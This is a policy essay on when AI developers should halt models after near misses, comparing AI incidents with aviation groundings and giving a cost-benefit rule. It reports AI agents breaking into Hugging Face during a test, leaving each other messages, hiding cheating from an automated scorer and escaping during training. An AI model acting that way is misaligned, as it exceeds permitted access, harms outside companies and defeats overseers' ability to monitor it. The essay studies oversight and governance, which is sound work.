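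In August, Reed Albergotti, technology editor of the news site Semafor, called for a halt at OpenAI. In *OpenAI needs to hit pause* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had "allowed" its models to conspire and escape, wording that puts the responsibility on the company.

Two of the other scientists who commented on the cancelled model cared more about who makes such decisions. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the cancellation but objected to leaving the choice to OpenAI's voluntary process and called for independent oversight. Barez also worried that companies might capture regulation for their own benefit. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield said that slowing down "isn't the point" and that companies' talk of it had produced little change. Newman-Griffis wants governments to set enforceable limits on how companies develop frontier AI.

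Independent oversight has some support from AI companies and in Congress. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and that OpenAI backed mandatory independent verification. In July, six House members from both parties proposed audits by firms that the Commerce Department would accredit, according to *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (Reuters, 2026). Even if an auditor finds a fault, somebody still has to decide whether to halt the model.

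President Trump opposes a slowdown. Condon reported that in late September he told journalists the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that a few days later he promised never to "stifle" AI and announced a voluntary accord with AI companies that included internal and external reviews. It also reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had played down fears of runaway AI and stressed each company's own responsibility for safety. Zuckerberg argued that the risk of lawsuits already gives companies strong reason to make their products safe.

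David Sacks, a presidential adviser, rejected the idea that developers need permission to slow down and told them to "go ahead". He and Trump would therefore allow voluntary halts like those OpenAI and Anthropic imposed on themselves in 2026, but they object to the government requiring them.

### Does the fault lie in the model?

Several writers think the fault behind the Hugging Face intrusion lay outside the AI model. A fault in the model itself would seem to justify withdrawing every copy, because the copies are identical.

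Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that investigators should examine the environment OpenAI designed and the decisions its managers made. If investigators concentrate on a "rogue" model, they may help the company defend itself. Singh also holds OpenAI responsible for the conditions that made the breach possible. OpenAI had trained the agents to persist at difficult tasks and gave them considerable freedom in how to do them. The journalist Eoin Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, dismisses many early reactions as panic and says that OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents.

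If these writers are right, withdrawing one model everywhere would leave much of the problem in place, because a different model in the same poorly isolated environment might do the same thing. OpenAI's own experiment partly supports them, since its models attacked far less often when they ran with the instructions and software of its products. But the environment cannot be the whole explanation, because the models also had to be inclined to break into other computers when they got stuck. Some customers will give them nearly as much freedom as OpenAI's testers did.

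Baronchelli's research shows that testing one agent alone does not always predict how a group will behave, and that the size of the group can change the outcome. This complicates the comparison with aircraft, because a door panel on one 737-9 is no more likely to come off when other 737-9s are flying nearby. A tester could clear a single copy of an agent and still miss what hundreds of copies do together, such as leaving each other messages, as OpenAI's agents did.

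### Reproducing the fault and repairing it

AI developers have one clear advantage over aircraft investigators, which is that they can often test a suspected cause in days. OpenAI could repeat the ExploitGym evaluation with different safeguards and count the attacks, whereas the investigators of the JetBlue A320 had only one unexplained movement to study, and it lasted a few seconds.

However, a repeat that goes well is weaker evidence than one that goes badly. Barez warns that tests cannot reveal everything a model might do in a new situation, and a model may behave differently if it interprets the situation as a test or, like Mythos 5, the live internet as a simulation.

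Repairs are also harder to verify. Barez points out that training a model to do better on the test it failed may leave the underlying cause in place, so developers need evidence that the improvement holds in other situations. Nobody has an approved design for how an agent should make decisions, whereas Boeing had one for the 737-9's door panel. Isolation is therefore the safer repair because, like the 787's steel enclosure, it can work even if the underlying fault isn't fixed.

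Aviation also offers an alternative to stopping the whole product. Airlines refused to use the latest version of the 737's flight management software, which handles navigation, because of a risk Boeing had identified. Aviation Week's *Boeing Rolling Back 737 Software To Keep MAX Deliveries Flowing* describes how Boeing returned to earlier software and kept delivering aircraft. An AI developer could similarly return to an earlier model or an earlier set of permissions.

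A stricter rule would keep a system stopped until somebody understood why it had failed. Regulators did not insist on this for the 787, although aviation is sometimes praised for it. Stan (2026), in *FBI probes software update behind US ground stop*, reports that a communications outage at all 22 US air traffic control centres stopped departures for hours in November 2026, and that the FBI was still examining a software update after flights had resumed. The rule would be even harder for AI developers to meet, because they often cannot say why a model took one action rather than another. It is more realistic to require a barrier that works without a full explanation.

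### Passengers, bystanders and substitutes

When the FAA grounded the 737-9, most passengers could fly on another aircraft that certainly did not have the suspect panel. AI customers can usually switch to another model too, but OpenAI and Anthropic models both broke into outside companies in 2026, so the replacement may have the same fault. Moving customers from one to the other might reduce the risk very little. Marcus's proposal avoids that problem by covering every developer's agents, but it would leave customers without a close substitute.

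Aircraft accidents mostly kill people who chose to fly, whereas the harm from the AI incidents fell on outsiders. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test, and it reported the attack to local police before it knew whose models were responsible, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). In this respect, an agent with internet access is more like a Cruise robotaxi than an airliner, and officials have usually been stricter when a failure could hurt bystanders.

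The case for halting is stronger when an AI agent could harm third parties. A customer may accept the risk that an agent will delete the customer's own files, but cannot accept a risk on behalf of a company the agent might attack.

### What halting costs

Stopping the use of something dangerous can also cause deaths. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this led to about 1,500 additional road deaths in the following year, roughly six times the number of passengers and crew killed on the four hijacked aircraft. Other researchers dispute how much of the increase came from people switching to cars. Fear was also a bigger cause of the switch than any official halt, since American airliners were flying again within days.

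Japan kept most of its reactors shut for years after the Fukushima accident of March 2011, and electricity prices rose as utilities imported fuel. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that at least 1,280 more people died in Japan's largest cities between 2011 and 2014 because they used less heating in cold weather. Germany sped up its own reactor closures after the accident. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's phase-out caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly from air pollution, because coal plants replaced much of the lost power.

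These are model estimates of the effects of closures lasting years after a major disaster, so they are weak evidence against a two-week halt after a near miss. But they show that a decision-maker has to consider what people will use instead, and that a halt does more harm as it covers more of an industry and lasts longer.

Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI. Many customers would lose time or money if a model disappeared, but they could use an older one or do the work themselves. The more serious harm might be to cybersecurity teams that use AI to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them. In September, OpenAI was expanding a programme called Daybreak to give a larger number of trusted groups access to its cyber defence tools. If a regulator withdrew those tools while criminals kept using stolen or published models, everyone else could be less safe.

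That is a good reason to exempt approved defenders, much as NIH exempted urgent projects from its 2014 pause on pathogen research. It is a weaker reason to let everyone else keep using agents, and an even weaker reason to oppose a training pause, which would let defenders keep what they already have but delay any help from the next model.

### If rivals keep going

Trump's main objection to a slowdown is that China would catch up. His allies also call AI companies' warnings overblown or self-serving, according to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026). Garekar thought neither major safety legislation nor global cooperation was likely before a serious incident.

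The best reply starts from Trump's own claim that the United States leads by a lot. A country with a large lead can pause for two weeks and still be ahead, so the claim is an argument against only a long or permanent pause. American companies have less room to pause, because they compete with each other as well as with China. In July, senior employees at several leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and calling on the government to support a global effort.

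Constantin (2026) reports in *“The world is right to be afraid,” Sam Altman says* that Altman said no company should make its safety depend on what others do. Ten days later, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models without any agreement with its competitors. A company can evidently halt on its own despite competitive pressure, though that pressure probably makes such halts shorter and rarer than they should be.

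How much this objection matters depends on why a company halts. If it stops training to repair a broken barrier around its own agents, the repair works whether or not anyone else stops, but rivals can undo most of the benefit of a halt meant to delay dangerous capabilities. The AI Futures Project's low estimate of what Anthropic's delay would achieve concerns the second kind of halt.

### The antitrust suit of September 2026

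The companies could respond to competitive pressure by all slowing down together, but US antitrust law may prevent them from agreeing to do so. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They also want to represent other subscribers across the country (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

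The plaintiffs say the companies coordinated mostly on 12 September. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay that day calling for the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed. The plaintiffs also cite the July statement as a sign that coordination began earlier. They argue slower progress would make their subscriptions worth less.

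They object to rivals taking the "shortcut" of an agreement among themselves, but not to one company slowing down by itself, safety regulation, or companies asking Congress for an exemption. The case therefore poses little threat to the halts examined here, such as a developer withdrawing its own faulty model. But it could discourage a joint pause after a near miss that revealed a weakness in every company's agents.

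Public statements of support may not amount to an agreement, so the plaintiffs will have to persuade the court that these statements did. But the companies already knew of the legal risk. In his essay, Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations, while Altman thought the work could begin without one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to give such powerful companies an exemption.

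Aviation largely avoids this problem because the FAA orders all airlines to ground an aircraft, so they do not have to agree with each other. A government order to AI developers would have the same advantage, which even the plaintiffs accept in principle. This is the strongest practical argument for Newman-Griffis's view that enforceable rules matter more than companies' promises to slow down.

### Would companies hide their near misses?

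If every reported near miss led to a long halt, developers would have a reason not to look for them. But commercial pressure already discourages them from acting on warnings. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) cites a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees told executives nobody was adequately monitoring new models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that OpenAI could release the models on time. No outside rule threatened OpenAI with a halt then, so removing such a threat would not have solved the problem.

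Aviation encourages reporting partly by protecting the person who reports. NASA has run a confidential reporting system since 1976, and the FAA generally does not penalise pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations. The FAA can still ground an aircraft if the reports reveal a fault. A law on AI could similarly protect employees who report a near miss, penalise concealment more heavily than the incident itself, and end a halt as soon as the developer proves it has fixed the fault. Cruise might have told regulators more in October 2023 if it had expected candour to shorten its suspension.

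Legal protection for staff does not help when they do not know what happened. In a Guardian article quoted by Common Dreams, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI point out that OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating from the automated scoring system. Finding that kind of incident requires better monitoring and outsiders who are free to publish what they see. Outsiders were the first to report both the Hugging Face intrusion and the takeover of the German wiki.

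### "Nobody died"

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing company Apollo Research, answered this objection the day after OpenAI disclosed its role in the intrusion. He said that nobody had intended the attack, that no human had been involved in carrying it out, and that it had caused real harm (Fortune, 2026). The article also mentions experts who expected governments to act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI". The comparison is apt because the Three Mile Island accident has no confirmed deaths either.

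Booth adds that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. That is plausible, but it does not show how likely an agent is to get into such systems or do serious damage there. Regulators grounded the 787, the 737-9 and the A320s with suspect software without waiting for a death, but in each case they could explain how the fault might physically cause a crash. An AI developer or regulator should be able to give a comparable explanation, such as how the code change that OpenAI's agents proposed at Hugging Face could have reached the developers who rely on Hugging Face's software.

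The lack of deaths is still a reason to prefer a short or partial halt when the path to a disaster is long and several defences remain, but it is a poor reason to continue deployment when most of the defences have already failed.

### A rule for deciding

A halt is worthwhile when the expected harm it avoids, plus the value of what people learn during it, exceeds its cost:

p × H × s + V > C

- p is the chance that the system will cause a serious accident during the proposed halt if it keeps running
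- H is the harm such an accident would do, including harm to outsiders
- s is the share of the risk that the halt would remove
- V is the value of what people can learn only by stopping
- C is the cost of the halt, including any harm from substitutes

Suppose a model that customers already use breaks into another company's systems during a test. The developer could withdraw it for four weeks or keep it available without internet access. In a separate case, agents escape during the training of an unreleased model, and the developer considers a two-week pause. All the figures below are invented to show how the rule works.

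| | Withdraw the model | Remove internet access | Pause training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious accident | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Harm if it happens | $20 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Share of the risk removed | 90% | 80% | 95% |
| Expected harm avoided | $18 million | $16 million | $38 million |
| Value of the lessons | $15 million | $10 million | $40 million |
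| Cost of the halt | $120 million | $12 million | $50 million |
| Benefit minus cost | −$87 million | +$14 million | +$28 million |

The withdrawal costs $120 million: $100 million in lost use, at $10 for each of ten million customers, and $20 million from slower security repairs. It fails the test, but removing internet access easily passes. The training pause also passes because no customer loses a service, the barrier has already failed once, and the lessons would apply to later models.

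These results depend heavily on the chance of an accident. Full withdrawal would pass if that chance were above about 1 in 170 instead of 1 in 1,000, and nobody can estimate the risk from an AI agent precisely enough to tell those figures apart. Removing internet access would still be the better choice at 1 in 170, because withdrawing the model as well would prevent little additional harm at a much higher cost. Full withdrawal makes more sense when the dangerous behaviour does not depend on one tool.

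Competitors affect the calculation through s. If half the risk moved to a competitor's model with the same fault, withdrawal would remove 45% of the risk instead of 90%, and the expected harm avoided would fall to $9 million.

The rule also helps the developer decide when to restart. Suppose engineers rebuild the barrier, outside testers fail to break it, and the chance of an accident in the next two weeks falls to 1 in 20,000. Continuing the pause would then avoid less than $1 million of expected harm. The developer should resume training, even if some questions about the agents' behaviour remained unanswered, unless it could still learn a great deal by extending the pause.

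A developer that counts only its own costs and benefits may get a different answer. If it expected to bear only a tenth of the harm and gain a tenth of the value of the lessons, the training pause would be worth $7.8 million to the company and still cost $50 million. Zuckerberg's argument about lawsuits works only if courts make companies pay for most of the damage they cause, which is difficult when victims cannot trace an attack or the losses exceed what the company can pay. This difference in incentives is a better reason for Barez's independent oversight than suspicion that a particular developer is dishonest.

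Uncomfortably, however, the rule would not have justified grounding the Boeing 737 MAX after its first crash. The FAA's assumptions implied about a 3% chance of another crash before the planned repair. If a crash killed 170 people and each life counted as $10 million, close to the value US agencies use, the expected loss was about $51 million. Spread over 400 aircraft and eight months, that is roughly $530 per aircraft per day, far less than it costs to leave an airliner idle. Even at a 25% chance of a crash, the expected loss is about $4,400 per aircraft per day, which is probably still too low to justify a grounding.

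The calculation leaves out much of the harm from a second crash, including the long grounding that followed and the damage to public trust. It also implies that a known defect in an airliner is acceptable if repairing it quickly is expensive enough, which most passengers would reject. Under US aviation law, the FAA grounds an aircraft after finding an unsafe condition and does not first have to show that the benefits exceed the costs. Weighing costs and benefits is most useful for choosing between measures, such as removing a tool or withdrawing a model. It cannot determine how much danger the public should have to accept from an AI agent, and no government has yet set that level.
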